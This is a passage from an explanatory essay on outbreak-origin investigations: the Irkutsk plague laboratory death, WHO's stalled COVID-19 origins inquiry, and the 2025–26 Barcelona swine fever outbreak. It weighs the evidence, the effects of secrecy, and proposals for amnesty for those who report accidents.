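Some experts doubt the broken-tube version, and the headline of Радио Свобода's interviews with specialists described it as "unlikely". *A Russian Lab Worker's Death Has Sparked Plague Fears* (Öz, 2026) points out that a laboratory that handles infectious organisms should not depend on the glass for protection. Staff open dangerous cultures inside ventilated cabinets, and a person who breaks a tube of plague bacteria knows at once that she needs antibiotics, which work well if she takes them early. For the story to be true, several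 defences must have failed, as several did at the Birmingham smallpox laboratory, and Shipilova or her colleagues must have kept quiet or misjudged the danger.

Shipilova could have had plague even if the account of the tube is wrong. She could have breathed in the bacteria without noticing any accident, or caught the disease from an animal outside work, since plague occurs naturally in the region. She could also have caught a different disease at the institute. Gennady Onishchenko, an epidemiologist and former head of Rospotrebnadzor, doubted that she had plague at all, according to Герцен.

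Ordinary pneumonia is a serious possibility. It occasionally kills healthy young adults, and doctors often fail to identify the microbe responsible. An untreated case of pneumonic plague might have infected some of the people closest to her, but officials reported no plague among her contacts, which is moderate evidence for the official account. The evidence is weaker than it could be because nobody outside the Russian government has seen the test results or knows whether the contacts received preventive antibiotics.

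The size of the response is weaker evidence of plague than it first appears. When someone from a plague laboratory dies of a fast-moving pneumonia, it is sensible to isolate everyone she met without waiting for test results. Vasily Vlassov, a professor at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, called the measures sensible and thought it unclear whether officials could have been more open if they were uncertain themselves. But they could have said they were uncertain. A statement that they had suspected plague, tested for it in a named laboratory and found none would have explained the quarantines, the suits and the governor's words.

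### WHO's questions

The International Health Regulations are a treaty that lets WHO ask a country to verify reports of a possible health emergency. WHO asked Russia about the Irkutsk death on Saturday 3 October, after seeing media reports, and Russia replied on the Monday, according to ABC News' *WHO officials say unclear how Russia plague lab worker died* (2026). WHO was not satisfied with the reply and asked for more, including:

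- what had caused the severe pneumonia, and which tests laboratories had done on samples from Shipilova
- which pathogen had prompted such extensive measures
- how the authorities had traced and monitored her contacts
- whether a second employee also had pneumonia of undetermined cause, as media had reported.

On 7 October WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that WHO could not make a full risk assessment without the full picture. Maria Van Kerkhove, who directs WHO's work on epidemics, replied "I know what you know from the media" when a reporter at the same briefing asked her about a possible incident in the laboratory.

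Reports differ even on the number of deaths. Patnaik (2026), in *Suspected Cases of Pneumonia in Russia*, wrote that WHO had sought information after two deaths, but ABC News and Associated Press reports of the briefing mention only Shipilova's. The second case was probably misread as a second death.

President Trump offered American help and said he would discuss the matter with President Putin. The United States also made a formal complaint about Russia's response (ABC News, *US issues formal complaint to Russia over response to suspected death*, 2026). On 8 October Rospotrebnadzor said there was no epidemic risk, while WHO and the United States kept asking for information (Chernova, Ullah and colleagues, *Russia says no epidemic risk as WHO pushes for transparency*, 2026).

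Nearly three weeks later, on 27 October, Young (2026) wrote in *Russia's plague lab mystery* that Russian officials had not disclosed the cause of the pneumonia or the reason for such an extensive response. WHO can ask questions, offer help and share what it knows with other countries, but it cannot enter a laboratory uninvited. The same limit shaped the dispute over access in China after COVID-19 appeared.

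### Who could promise not to punish

Etsy's promises to its engineers and the FAA's promises to pilots assume that the organisation making the promise doesn't have the facts and wants them.

In Sverdlovsk the army may have known the facts within days. Its officers could have questioned both shifts without blaming anyone, recorded every assumption and fitted better filters, and the people living downwind would still have heard that contaminated meat was the cause. A blameless review helps staff share information with their organisation, but it doesn't make the organisation tell anyone else. Protection from punishment would have meant more to Abramova and Grinberg, who had evidence and were willing to share it. Only the state could have offered that protection, and it was sending the KGB for their files.

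If there was an accident in Irkutsk, a colleague who saw it would have several reasons to keep quiet. Gefen reported that the authorities had opened a criminal investigation into safety failures, so her account could become evidence against her or her friends. Judy Twigg, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, told Keaten that Russia had made it a crime in 2020 to spread "false information" about threats to public safety. She said silence was "the one safe move" for everyone below the top. Rospotrebnadzor could promise such a witness immunity, but it runs the institute and has already announced that nothing happened there. The witness would have to contradict the agency to use its promise, and the promise would not bind prosecutors.

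The same fear makes it hard to clear the institute if it is innocent. Shipilova's colleagues told People of Baikal that she was diligent and that the safety rules were extremely strict. This may be true, but they would have had good reason to say it whatever had happened. An institute whose staff could safely report an accident could much more easily convince people that none had happened.

Governments have their own incentives to withhold bad news. Twigg called the Irkutsk case "less a failure to respond than a failure of candor", and argued that governments like Russia's treat bad news as a question of loyalty. An admission would also cause Moscow trouble abroad. Russia's anti-plague institutes have helped to prevent outbreaks, but they also supported the Soviet weapons programme, according to a biodefence expert whom Young interviewed. Foreign governments would therefore probably ask what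 kind of work had gone wrong.

Like NASA, which runs the American reporting system for pilots, WHO collects reports and has no power to punish. But a country cannot report an outbreak anonymously. The FAA agreed to waive penalties for pilots who report, but no group of governments has agreed to spare a reporting country from suspicion, travel restrictions and lost trade. Russia's silence has also hurt Russia, since it drew a diplomatic complaint and brought worldwide attention to a death that may have had nothing to do with the institute.

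Outsiders therefore need evidence that the state does not hold, and in Irkutsk they have little. Sverdlovsk had enough victims for their locations to form a line on a map, which a single death cannot do. Shipilova's mother, a former doctor, told the independent outlet Glubina that she had not received official documents giving the cause of death. Neighbours and journalists could describe the response in detail but not the reason for it. The authorities control the records most likely to help, which are the hospital's notes, the test results and the institute's logs.

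The best hope of an answer may be a tissue sample, which an independent laboratory could test for plague, though a positive result would not show how Shipilova caught it. Such samples can remain useful for decades. *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* describes how scientists sequenced the genome of the Sverdlovsk bacterium from the tissue of people who died in the outbreak.

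## The origin of COVID-19: an inquiry without the records

WHO had already run into the limit that stopped it in Irkutsk when it investigated the origin of COVID-19 in China. On 31 December 2019, its China office learned of cases of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, which were caused by a new coronavirus, SARS-CoV-2. Governments have reported more than 7 million deaths from the disease, and WHO estimates the true toll at 20 million or more. The fullest international inquiry so far, WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), did not establish how the first person caught the virus.

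### Two explanations

Many virologists think that people caught the virus from animals, as they did in the SARS epidemic of 2002–03, probably through the trade in live wildlife. Edward Holmes, Andrew Rambaut, Kristian Andersen and Robert Garry, who study how viruses evolve, defend this view in *How conspiracy theories about COVID’s origins are hampering our ability to prevent* (The Conversation, 2025). Much of the evidence comes from the Huanan Seafood Market in Wuhan. A large share of the earliest known patients worked there, shopped there or lived nearby. Swabs from its stalls contained the virus alongside genetic traces of raccoon dogs, which can catch it. However, nobody has found an infected animal from the market or its suppliers, and an infected person could have brought the virus in.

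Other researchers suspect a research accident, either in a laboratory or while scientists were collecting samples from bats. Alina Chan, a molecular biologist at the Broad Institute in Massachusetts, argued for this in The New York Times in 2024. The pandemic began in Wuhan, where the Wuhan Institute of Virology is a leading centre for research on related viruses. Chan noted that the institute's scientists did some of this work at BSL-2 and were partners in a rejected 2018 grant proposal that included altering such viruses. However, nobody has shown that any laboratory had SARS-CoV-2, or a relative close enough to have given rise to it, before the outbreak.

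### The joint mission

In May 2020, WHO's member states asked for a search for the source of the virus. In July, WHO and China agreed that Chinese scientists would carry out the first studies and international experts would review the results with them (WHO, 2020). The terms did not provide for an audit of any laboratory.

The joint study ran from 14 January to 10 February 2021, with 17 Chinese and 17 international experts. The international experts spent the first two weeks in quarantine. They later spent a few hours at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, where staff said they followed the proper procedures, but the visitors did not inspect the institute's safety arrangements. In the joint report, published in March (WHO, 2021), the experts rated spread through an intermediate animal as "likely to very likely" and a laboratory incident as "extremely unlikely".

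Earlier that month, scientists had complained in an open letter, reported by Health Policy Watch, that the mission's visiting experts could not get raw data on the early cases or speak freely to early patients and responders, and that both halves of the team had to agree on the final text. A chronicle by the state news agency Xinhua, published in China Daily's *China releases chronicle of international cooperation on WHO-convened Global Study of Origins* (2021), called China's conduct open and transparent. Officials said that the visiting experts had seen the patient data but could not copy it because of privacy law. Even if that was so, the experts could not reanalyse the data without a copy.

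The rule that both sides must agree affected what the report said about laboratories. Peter Ben Embarek, who led the international team for WHO, told Danish television in August 2021 that 48 hours before the mission ended, the two sides were still arguing over whether to mention the laboratory hypothesis. He said his Chinese counterpart agreed to mention it on condition that the report recommended no specific studies of it. He also said that a researcher catching the virus while sampling bats would count as one of the likely routes. He later told The Washington Post that English-language coverage had mistranslated him, and would not say more. Unless the translation was badly wrong, the experts negotiated this part of the report, so a reader cannot tell how far "extremely unlikely" reflects the evidence.

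Tedros, WHO's director-general, kept every hypothesis open when the report appeared. "No single research trip can provide all the answers," he said, according to WHO. In July 2021 he proposed a second phase that would include audits of laboratories in Wuhan. Zeng Yixin, a deputy health minister, rejected the plan within a week as contrary to common sense and science. Chinese officials argued that the first phase, whose rating of the laboratory hypothesis Chinese experts had helped to write, had already dealt with the laboratory question and that the search should move to other countries.

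### The American intelligence assessments

In May 2021 President Biden asked the US intelligence agencies for their own assessment of the virus's origin. That year four agencies and the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates their analysis, favoured an animal source with low confidence. One agency favoured a laboratory incident with moderate confidence, and three did not favour either explanation.

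By June 2023 the Department of Energy and the FBI both favoured a laboratory incident, for different reasons, and the CIA was undecided. The agencies reported no direct evidence of an accident at a Wuhan laboratory or of the virus's presence in one before the pandemic. In January 2025 the CIA said a research-related origin was more likely, with low confidence.

A reader learns little from counting the US agencies on each side. According to WHO, they differed largely in how they weighed the same kinds of material and the same gaps. None of them published the underlying intelligence, so nobody outside the US government can check their reasoning, though they may have had good reason to protect their sources.

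### What the advisory group asked for

In late 2021 WHO set up the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO), made up of 27 experts from different countries. They met 52 times and worked mainly from published research because they never saw raw data from any source. In their June 2025 report, they called spillover from animals the best-supported hypothesis. They could neither confirm nor exclude a laboratory accident, since China had not supplied what they needed to assess one. They found no scientific evidence that favoured deliberate manipulation of the virus over natural evolution.

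The group or WHO had asked for the following, and by June 2025 had not received it.

| Records, samples or access | Asked of | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 508 virus sequences from patients in January and February 2020 | China's national bioinformation centre | Not released |
| Species, numbers and sources of the animals sold at Huanan and other Wuhan markets | China | Not supplied |
| Tests on animals from supplier farms, and sampling of farms, hunters and traders | China | No results supplied since the 2021 report |
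| Staff health and absence records from the Wuhan Institute of Virology and the Wuhan Center for Disease Control | China | Not supplied |
| Audits, biosafety records and inventories from both laboratories | China | Refused |
| Interviews with staff of both laboratories | China | Refused |
| Data behind the American government's reports | United States | Not granted |
| Information behind a German government report | Germany | Reply that the report was not finished |

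The Wuhan Center for Disease Control is on the list partly because of its location. WHO recorded in the joint report that the center's laboratory had moved to a site near the Huanan market on 2 December 2019.

The group's comparison of the two hypotheses was uneven. Scientists could publish studies of bats, patients and market swabs, whereas only the laboratories and the Chinese government had the laboratory records. But China also withheld evidence that could have confirmed an animal source. After new SARS cases in late 2003, Chinese scientists tested animals in a Guangdong market, found the virus in 14 of 18, and then inspected farms in 12 provinces. They have published nothing comparable for COVID-19.

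The group's Chinese, Russian and Cambodian members asked WHO not to list them as authors, and a fourth member resigned two weeks before publication. A Cuban member signed but objected to assessing the laboratory hypothesis at all. *COVID's origins*, an article in *Nature* by 23 of the 27 original members, restated the findings. One critic told the news agency IPS (2025) that the report added "almost nothing" to what independent investigators had already found. That is largely true of its conclusions, but its list of missing evidence was the fullest published until then.

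### Governments announce their answers

Two governments announced conclusions about the origin in April 2025, before the advisory group had finished. The Trump administration replaced the government's COVID-19 information site with the White House page *Lab Leak* (2025). Much of the page followed a congressional report in which the group found no new data. China issued a white paper declaring the search on its territory complete and blaming imported frozen goods. The group found no new evidence for the frozen-goods explanation either. China also wanted investigators to look at laboratories in other countries.

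A month earlier, German newspapers had revealed that in 2020 the country's foreign intelligence service put the chance that the pandemic began with a laboratory accident at 80 to 95%. The government had not published the assessment.

In July 2026 the White House renewed its lab-leak claims and accused Anthony Fauci, who led the US infectious disease institute during the pandemic, of pushing a "preferred narrative" of natural origin, according to Times of Oman's *White House reignites COVID lab-leak debate* (2026).

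### How accusation and secrecy fed each other

The first punishments came before anyone outside China had made accusations. On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues about patients with an illness like SARS. Police reprimanded him for spreading false statements. He caught the virus and died in February 2020, and the following month national investigators found the reprimand improper. By then, anyone in Wuhan with useful information had seen that people could be punished for speaking early.

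American politicians blamed the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army had brought the virus to Wuhan. In April 2020 Australia called for an independent inquiry, and within weeks China imposed heavy tariffs on Australian barley. As other governments increasingly presented an investigation as a way to convict China, allowing an inspection looked more like a concession, and each refusal made the accusers more confident. US intelligence analysts concluded in 2021 that China's obstruction reflected both its frustration at this political pressure and its own uncertainty about where an investigation could lead.

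Other people also had reasons to avoid an answer, or to want a particular one:

- **Traders and farmers.** WHO notes that Chinese law prohibits the wildlife trade in such markets, so a trader who described the animals on a stall might be confessing to an offence.
- **Laboratory staff in Wuhan.** An admission could have cost them their careers or their liberty.
- **The Chinese government.** It faced blame and demands for compensation under either explanation.
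- **American funders.** The National Institutes of Health had paid for some coronavirus research in Wuhan through a non-profit organisation, EcoHealth Alliance.
- **Virologists abroad.** Some had worked with the Wuhan laboratories, and many feared new restrictions on their research.
- **American politicians.** A laboratory accident would give them somebody to blame, in Beijing or in Washington.

Conflicts of interest among scientists further complicated the inquiry. Peter Daszak, then president of EcoHealth Alliance, organised a letter to *The Lancet* in February 2020 that condemned "conspiracy theories" about the virus's origin. The journal published a fuller account of his interests only in 2021, after he had served on the WHO's mission to Wuhan.

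Holmes, Rambaut, Andersen and Garry co-wrote an influential paper in March 2020 that dismissed every laboratory scenario as implausible. Messages that Congress later obtained showed they had taken a laboratory origin seriously in the preceding weeks. They say the evidence changed their minds, as it should in science, while their critics see a cover-up. The messages would have done much less damage if the paper had included these doubts and explained what resolved them.

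In August 2026 David Morens, a former senior adviser to Fauci, pleaded guilty to conspiracy over hidden government records. Prosecutors had accused him of using personal email to conceal exchanges about coronavirus research, according to NPR's *Former Fauci adviser Dr. David Morens pleads guilty to concealing COVID-related records* (2026). His plea confirms that an American official hid correspondence about that research, but it is not evidence of where the virus came from.

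### How much concealment proves

People who suspect a laboratory accident often ask why China would hide records that would clear it. They point to specific acts as well as general secrecy. The Wuhan Institute of Virology took a database of viruses offline in September 2019 and blamed hacking attempts. In January 2020, Chinese health officials told laboratories to destroy early patient samples or hand them over, and later called the order a biosafety measure.

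The same government also hid evidence that pointed to the market. The joint mission found no verified reports of live mammals on sale there in 2019, but researchers counting wildlife for another purpose documented 38 species on sale in Wuhan between May 2017 and November 2019. Chinese scientists swabbed the market early in 2020, but outsiders saw the animal genetic data only in 2023. Governments have covered up natural outbreaks as well as laboratory leaks. China concealed cases of SARS, a virus that came from animals, in 2003, and the Soviet Union lied about the laboratory leak at Sverdlovsk.

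A refusal is evidence for an accident only to the extent that a government would be more likely to refuse after an accident than without one. Suppose that a government in China's position would refuse a laboratory audit 95 times in 100 if the laboratory had leaked the virus, and 80 times in 100 if it had not. The refusal would multiply the odds of a leak by 95/80, or about 1.2, which is a small increase. If an innocent government would refuse only half the time, the multiplier would be 1.9. These figures are invented, but the disagreement is largely about how often an innocent government would refuse. Someone who thinks Beijing rarely opens sensitive institutions to foreigners will learn little from the refusal, but it is stronger evidence for someone who thinks an innocent China would have done almost anything to clear its name.

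Some people who favour an animal source mistakenly treat the lack of evidence from the laboratories as if someone had searched them. The lack of evidence does weigh somewhat against an accident, because American agencies with secret sources had found no direct evidence of one by 2023. It would weigh much more if an investigator had read the staff health records and found nothing.

### The case for amnesty

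China would have benefited in December 2019 from a reporting rule like the one that protects American pilots. A trader whose animals were sick, or a technician with a fever, could have come forward without penalty. The authorities could still have examined the animals on the stalls, the suppliers' invoices and the contents of the freezers, and taken blood samples from staff. The rule would have helped whichever explanation is right. Few people had died by then, so officials would have given up little by promising not to punish those who came forward. The rule would have had to be in place already, because officials closed and disinfected the market on 1 January.

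The argument for an amnesty now is that it would give up very little. Nobody has stood trial for causing the pandemic, and no foreign court could realistically bring a Wuhan technician or trader before it. A credible account of the pandemic's origin would help governments decide whether to spend more on policing wildlife farms or laboratories, though both need attention anyway. An amnesty could also be conditional. After apartheid, South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission offered amnesty only to individuals who fully disclosed their political crimes, and it refused most applicants.

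### The case against it

The most obvious objection is the scale of the deaths. Under David Marx's rule, an honest slip deserves the same treatment whether it kills nobody or 20 million people, which few bereaved families would accept. The rule also depends on knowing what the person chose to do. A blanket promise of no blame, made before anyone has the facts, might protect a director who knowingly approved dangerous work in poor containment as well as a technician whose glove tore. James Reason opposed amnesties for recklessness, and an institution that expected forgiveness for the worst possible accident would have less reason to pay for safety.

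Nobody could make the promise binding, either. WHO can't waive another country's claims, and governments do not reliably honour their predecessors' promises. Fauci's case shows how such a promise can go wrong, though nobody accuses him of a laboratory error. President Biden pardoned him preemptively in January 2025. When Senator Rand Paul summoned him in July 2026, he refused to answer questions, arguing that Paul only wanted grounds to prosecute him. Popli (2026) explains in *Fauci Pleads the Fifth at Senate Hearing on COVID* that the pardon covered past conduct but not false statements in new testimony. Paul replied that someone who told the truth ran no risk of perjury.

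*Anthony Fauci and the Justice Department* (Brandenburg, 2026) reports that Fauci invoked his constitutional right to silence more than 100 times. President Trump had tried to declare Biden's pardons void, and a former prosecutor who supports Trump thought this had strengthened Fauci's grounds for silence (Raw Story, *Trump's voided presidential pardon backfires in Fauci fight*, 2026). Paul's committee voted in August to hold Fauci in contempt, but as of late September the Justice Department had not said whether it would prosecute.

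Investigators need protection for what witnesses tell them, which a pardon for past acts does not provide. Even that protection would not have removed Fauci's main fear, because it normally excludes lies. A witness who expects hostile prosecutors may worry that they will treat an honest mistake of memory as a lie.

An amnesty would also have to address victims' claims. South Africa's Constitutional Court ruled in 1996 that an amnesty could end families' right to sue, and relied on a settlement that the country's own representatives had negotiated. COVID-19 killed people in almost every country, and nobody can negotiate for all their families. Some claims have already reached court. In March 2025 an American judge ordered China to pay the state of Missouri about $24 billion for hoarding protective equipment, in a case that China did not defend.

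A technician who made an honest mistake deserves amnesty however many people died, but a government that hid the mistake has a much weaker claim to it. If the amnesty covers only the technician, though, her government remains liable and still has a reason to keep her quiet, and it controls her job, her passport and the police. This is why some proposals would set up a standing international investigator, with agreed rules on evidence, before the next outbreak.

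### What has probably gone for good

The most valuable evidence for an animal source was probably the live animals on sale in late December 2019. Officials sampled 457 animals in and around the market from 1 January, but these were mostly strays, rodents and carcasses, and few belonged to the most suspected species. WHO thinks that many animals had already been removed. Testing at the supplier farms is now unlikely to reveal the source unless somebody stored samples from that time.

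On the laboratory side, a new blood test could not show whether a researcher caught the virus in November 2019, because nearly everyone has since had an infection, a vaccine or both. Only blood stored at the time could show that. Any patient samples that laboratories destroyed in January 2020 can no longer be tested, and witnesses would now have to recall ordinary working days from seven years ago.

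Doctors also missed mild cases at the start. Chinese researchers searched 76,253 medical files for early patients, but their strict definition would have excluded many people who were only moderately ill. They tested 43,850 stored samples from Wuhan blood donors and found no antibodies. This makes wide circulation before December 2019 unlikely but does not rule out a few infections.

Other evidence may survive. The 508 sequences were uploaded to a Chinese database, the laboratories may still have their notebooks and inventories, and wholesalers may have kept invoices. WHO's group also wants scientists to test archived samples from people who had flu-like illnesses in East and Southeast Asia in the autumn of 2019. A positive sample from Wuhan could help date the first infections, and hospitals could provide samples without anyone having to confess to anything.

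## Barcelona 2025–26: a laboratory suspected of causing a swine fever outbreak

No outside investigator has compared the COVID-19 virus with the samples the Wuhan laboratories kept in their freezers. Near Barcelona, scientists made that kind of comparison within five weeks of the discovery of an outbreak of African swine fever, which kills pigs and wild boar but does not infect people. The virus in the dead boar did not match the strains they tested from the suspected laboratory. A year after the discovery, though, nobody had established where the virus came from, and a criminal investigation was still open.

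### An outbreak next door

On 25 and 26 November 2025, rural officers recovered two dead boar in Cerdanyola del Vallès, just outside Barcelona. One had died on the campus of the Autonomous University of Barcelona and the other in the nearest village. The campus also houses IRTA-CReSA, an animal health centre run by IRTA, Catalonia's public agricultural research institute. The centre has BSL-3 laboratories and had worked on the swine fever virus for about 18 years. It was the only place in the area running experiments with the live virus.

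IRTA-CReSA also tests boar from all over Catalonia that may have died of an infectious disease, so it discovered the outbreak itself. According to its *Outbreak of African Swine Fever in Catalonia* (2026), its tests were positive on 27 November, and the Spanish agriculture ministry's laboratory near Madrid confirmed them that night. Natàlia Majó, who heads the centre's animal health programme, says in Pig Progress' *Inside Spain’s ASF crisis* (2026) that staff knew at once they were "in the middle of a hurricane".

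Spain is Europe's largest pig producer and had not had a case since 1994. Rios Herruzo (2026), in *¿De dónde vino la peste porcina?*, reports that the discovery immediately blocked more than a hundred export certificates for 40 countries. A farmers' union estimates the losses over the following year at €1,044 million, although the virus never reached a farm.

The obvious explanation was that a boar had eaten contaminated food, perhaps a discarded sandwich containing pork from an affected country. The virus can survive for months in chilled meat, and the disease has often crossed long distances this way. The ministry had already rated the area at maximum risk, according to Ara's *The epicenter of the swine fever outbreak was already classified*. As in Wuhan, the outbreak appeared near a laboratory that studied the same kind of virus, in a place that was at risk for other reasons.

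### The report that raised the laboratory question

Spain's agriculture ministry announced a second inquiry into the outbreak's origin on 5 December (Ministerio de Agricultura, 2025). The European Union's reference laboratory for the disease, also near Madrid, had sequenced the outbreak virus and found that it belonged to none of the genetic groups circulating in the EU. It closely resembled the virus that appeared in Georgia in 2007, which laboratories often use in experiments.

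When a virus multiplies, it occasionally miscopies its genome, and its descendants inherit the errors. A virus that had passed from animal to animal since 2007 should have collected some errors, whereas one stored in a freezer might have changed little. The ministry therefore concluded that the outbreak virus might have come from a containment facility. It did not name a facility, but only one nearby was a candidate.

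Inherited errors can also link an outbreak to a particular laboratory. Two viruses that share several rare errors probably have a recent common ancestor. The swine fever virus changes slowly, and the groups descended from the Georgian virus share more than 99% of their DNA, so a few differences can matter a great deal.

3tres3, a pig industry website, reports that the outbreak virus matched the Georgian virus in five of the six stretches of DNA that the reference laboratory uses to sort these viruses. In the sixth, it had a mutation that scientists had not seen in 1,186 related viruses. Across the whole genome, IRTA-CReSA counts 27 mutations that separate the outbreak virus from the Georgian group, 14 of them previously unknown. The outbreak virus had also lost a large piece of DNA that all the other known groups have.

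These differences made a recent escape of the ordinary laboratory strain less likely. But investigators still had to sequence the centre's own viruses, because one of them might have had the same pattern. Officials made several reassuring announcements before anyone had sequenced them.

| Date | Announcement | Samples from the centre compared | Still pending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December | Outbreak virus belongs to a new genetic group | None | Any comparison with the centre's strains |
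| 19 December | EU veterinary team found no obvious escape route | None | Sequencing of the centre's strains |
| 22 December | Catalan audit found the facilities adequate for BSL-3 | None | Sequencing of the centre's strains |
| 30 December | Catalan government's comparison found no match | 17 of 19 | Two samples, further studies and the ministry's own comparison |
| 9 February | Ministry's report found no match | 81 | Court and administrative inquiries |

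The Institute for Research in Biomedicine in Barcelona (IRB) carried out the Catalan government's comparison. Science Media Centre España reported the figure of 17 out of 19, while IRTA-CReSA later put the number of samples at 41. The two organisations may have counted different things, or the IRB may have sequenced more samples after the press conference.

### What a mismatch cannot exclude

Even a match would not have proved that the virus came from the centre. Many laboratories use the Georgian strain, and the centre could have acquired the outbreak virus from the infected carcasses it had been receiving since November. Investigators would have needed to find the outbreak virus in a sample that the centre had frozen before the outbreak.

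A mismatch shows that the outbreak virus did not come from the strains that scientists compared. It leaves some other possibilities:

- **A strain that nobody sampled.** The centre might have held a virus that was missing from its inventory, or thrown one away.
- **A virus that changed during an experiment.** A strain can mutate inside an animal. Scientists therefore sequenced tissue from the centre's infected animals as well as the stocks it had injected into them.
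- **A neighbour's virus.** A private company also worked on the premises, and the EU team asked for its viruses to be sequenced too. That work was under way in December.
- **Another laboratory.** In a presentation that month, the Ministerio de Agricultura described the laboratory hypothesis as a leak from a facility "in Spain or abroad".

The first possibility is hard to rule out but not very likely. The EU team reviewed the centre's list of strains and its records of what had entered and left. To be the source, the centre would have had to hold a virus that had all those unusual features and was missed by both the records and the sampling. The comparison is therefore strong evidence that the centre was not the source.

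The organisations involved stated this conclusion with different degrees of confidence. IRB Barcelona ruled out the centre "on the basis of the available genetic evidence" and left the final conclusion to the authorities. The centre wrote that the ministry's report had "ruled out any possibility" of an escape from its facilities. But the ministry's scientific committee wrote in the Ministerio de Agricultura's *Informe inicial en relación con el brote de peste porcina africana* (2026) that it was premature to give a definite verdict on the origin while the court and other authorities were still investigating.

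The next day, Pig Progress' *ASF Spain* said, without that caution, that the report had confirmed the virus did not escape from a laboratory. Scientists had compared the outbreak virus with only one centre's strains, so they could not rule out an escape from another laboratory.

### Six inquiries at once

By the middle of December, six groups were working on the origin of the outbreak, and only one of them could search the building.

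| Inquiry | Who ran it | What it could require |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing the source | Spanish agriculture ministry, under EU animal health law | An official inquiry, with the ministry's own laboratory to do the sequencing |
| Scientific committee | Nine experts appointed by the ministry | Nothing directly, because its role was to advise |
| EU veterinary team | European Commission, at the ministry's request | Nothing directly, because it gave technical help and relied on what the centre presented |
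| Audit of the facilities | Six European containment experts appointed by the Catalan government | Access through the government, which is responsible for IRTA |
| Genome comparison | IRB, for the Catalan government | Nothing, because it analysed the samples it was given |
| Criminal investigation | A court in Cerdanyola, with Spain's Civil Guard and the Catalan police | Searches and seizures, with the case file kept secret |

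Several of these inquiries were less thorough or less independent than they appeared. The EU team visited on 11 and 12 December but, for reasons of safety and time, looked at photographs and videos instead of entering the high-containment area. According to the centre, its operator, IRTA, coordinated the Catalan audit. One member of the ministry's committee coordinated the EU reference laboratory that had sequenced the virus, according to the Ministerio de Agricultura (2025).

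The Catalan president, Salvador Illa, told parliament on 17 December that nothing suggested the virus had come from a laboratory. In the same speech he announced that the IRB would compare the genomes, so he gave his opinion before he had the best evidence.

The Catalan government had reason to defend its own centre, but the Spanish ministry had publicly raised the suspicion, so a match would have made it look right. Both their laboratories found no match, and the two results together are more convincing than either alone.

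They could get that far because the centre had kept its material. Its freezers held both current strains and ones it no longer used, and its staff had taken tissue from every animal at the end of each experiment. The authorities published most of their findings within weeks, including the EU team's admission that it had not gone inside, but initially kept the virus's full sequence confidential, so other scientists could not immediately check the comparison.

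### Suspects in their own investigation

While the inquiries continued, about 40 of the centre's staff were testing boar for the outbreak, including at weekends. Catalan police stood guard to make sure the staff handled the carcasses correctly. Carles Vilalta, who analysed the data, told Pig Progress that journalists approached staff who had gone out for coffee and asked why the police were there.

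Majó and her colleague Joaquim Segalés, a pathologist, accepted that the ministry had to consider an escape, but objected that it had presented this as the only hypothesis. In its statement of 5 December, the ministry did discuss only the laboratory in any detail, although the presentation later that month also included the possibility of an unknown strain circulating in Europe or Asia. The ministry could easily have added a sentence about the food theory. But it published the news on the day it received the sequencing report, and if it had waited and the centre had turned out to be the source, people would have suspected a cover-up.

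The centre's scientists had answered about 80 media requests in a week, but they stopped after 5 December. Segalés said that the Catalan government and the centre's communications staff had advised silence because "we have been pointed out as potentially guilty". The scientists would say nothing more until they had proof of their innocence.

The police searched the centre for several hours on 18 December and took documents, computers and samples of its virus strains, according to Libertad Digital's *Nuevo registro en el laboratorio de la Generalidad para aclarar el origen* (2026). The public silence had begun almost two weeks earlier, so the accusation alone was enough to cause it.

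Despite the silence towards journalists, the centre showed the EU team its records, and nothing made public suggests that anybody withheld information from investigators. But staff had good reason to be careful, because the Catalan government had said that the police could have access to its audit. Anyone who spoke frankly to the auditors might also be giving evidence in a criminal case.

The centre estimates that the virus reached the area in September or October. If a technician had remembered in December that she once skipped part of the shower routine when leaving the laboratory in September, the auditors would have wanted to know, even though the lapse might have had nothing to do with the outbreak. A lawyer would probably have told her to keep quiet. This is why Annex 13 keeps air safety investigations separate from proceedings over blame.

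The search did have advantages. The police could choose which samples to take instead of relying on the centre's selection. They also secured the computers before anyone could have altered the records, which no independent investigator did in Wuhan.

The genome results probably made it safer to talk. Segalés called the IRB's findings "a big relief". Once the technician knew that the outbreak virus did not match the strains she had handled, she could mention the shower without seeming to confess to causing a billion euros of damage. This is a reason to sequence a suspected laboratory's strains as early as possible. But investigators can't postpone all their interviews until the results arrive, because people forget what they did on an ordinary day.

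Segalés said most staff had thought an escape impossible because their precautions had worked for 18 years. That record is weak evidence, since a laboratory can release a virus without noticing. Majó pointed out that foot-and-mouth virus, which escaped from Pirbright in 2007, spreads more easily than swine fever virus and can travel through the air. But it probably left Pirbright through the drains, so the centre's waste treatment is a better reason to doubt a similar escape. The centre incinerates solid waste and treats liquid waste with caustic soda for at least 12 hours before releasing it.

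### After the ministry's report

On 16 February the centre announced that its staff would talk to the media again. Its director general, Josep Usall, said he was pleased that "this suspicion has been lifted". IRTA-CReSA believes investigators should go back to looking for contaminated food.

On 30 June 2026 the police searched the centre again, as well as the Severo Ochoa molecular biology centre in Madrid. Quintana (2026), in *Mossos y Guardia Civil registran de nuevo la sede del IRTA*, reports that the court ordered the operation under secrecy, so the public does not know what the police were looking for or whether they had found a reason to doubt the genome results. The court may only have wanted more samples to compare.

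The centre replied that it was cooperating fully and that three independent technical assessments had found no deficiency in its protocols. The three were the audit that IRTA had coordinated, the work of the ministry and the EU team, and the IRB's genome comparison, which did not examine protocols. The centre's case rests mainly on the genomes, and that evidence is stronger than its reply suggested.

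Secrecy can protect an investigation, but it also prolongs suspicion. Staff who believed in February that they had been cleared could not know in July what the court suspected, or whether it suspected any of them. In a blameless review, they would have learned by then what had been found and what would change.

By May the Ministerio de Agricultura (2026) had counted 325 infected boar in 13 municipalities. By late November there were almost 460, according to Rios Herruzo, and the investigation into the origin was still open. The remaining hypotheses were an accidental release from a laboratory, natural spread from other European outbreaks, deliberate introduction, and long-distance transport by people, including in contaminated food.

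The failure to find the outbreak's source is not strong evidence against the centre. Belgium and Sweden both eradicated outbreaks in wild boar without finding the source. The theory that contaminated food caused the outbreak is plausible, but it has gained support mostly because the laboratory theory has weakened, and nobody has found the food.

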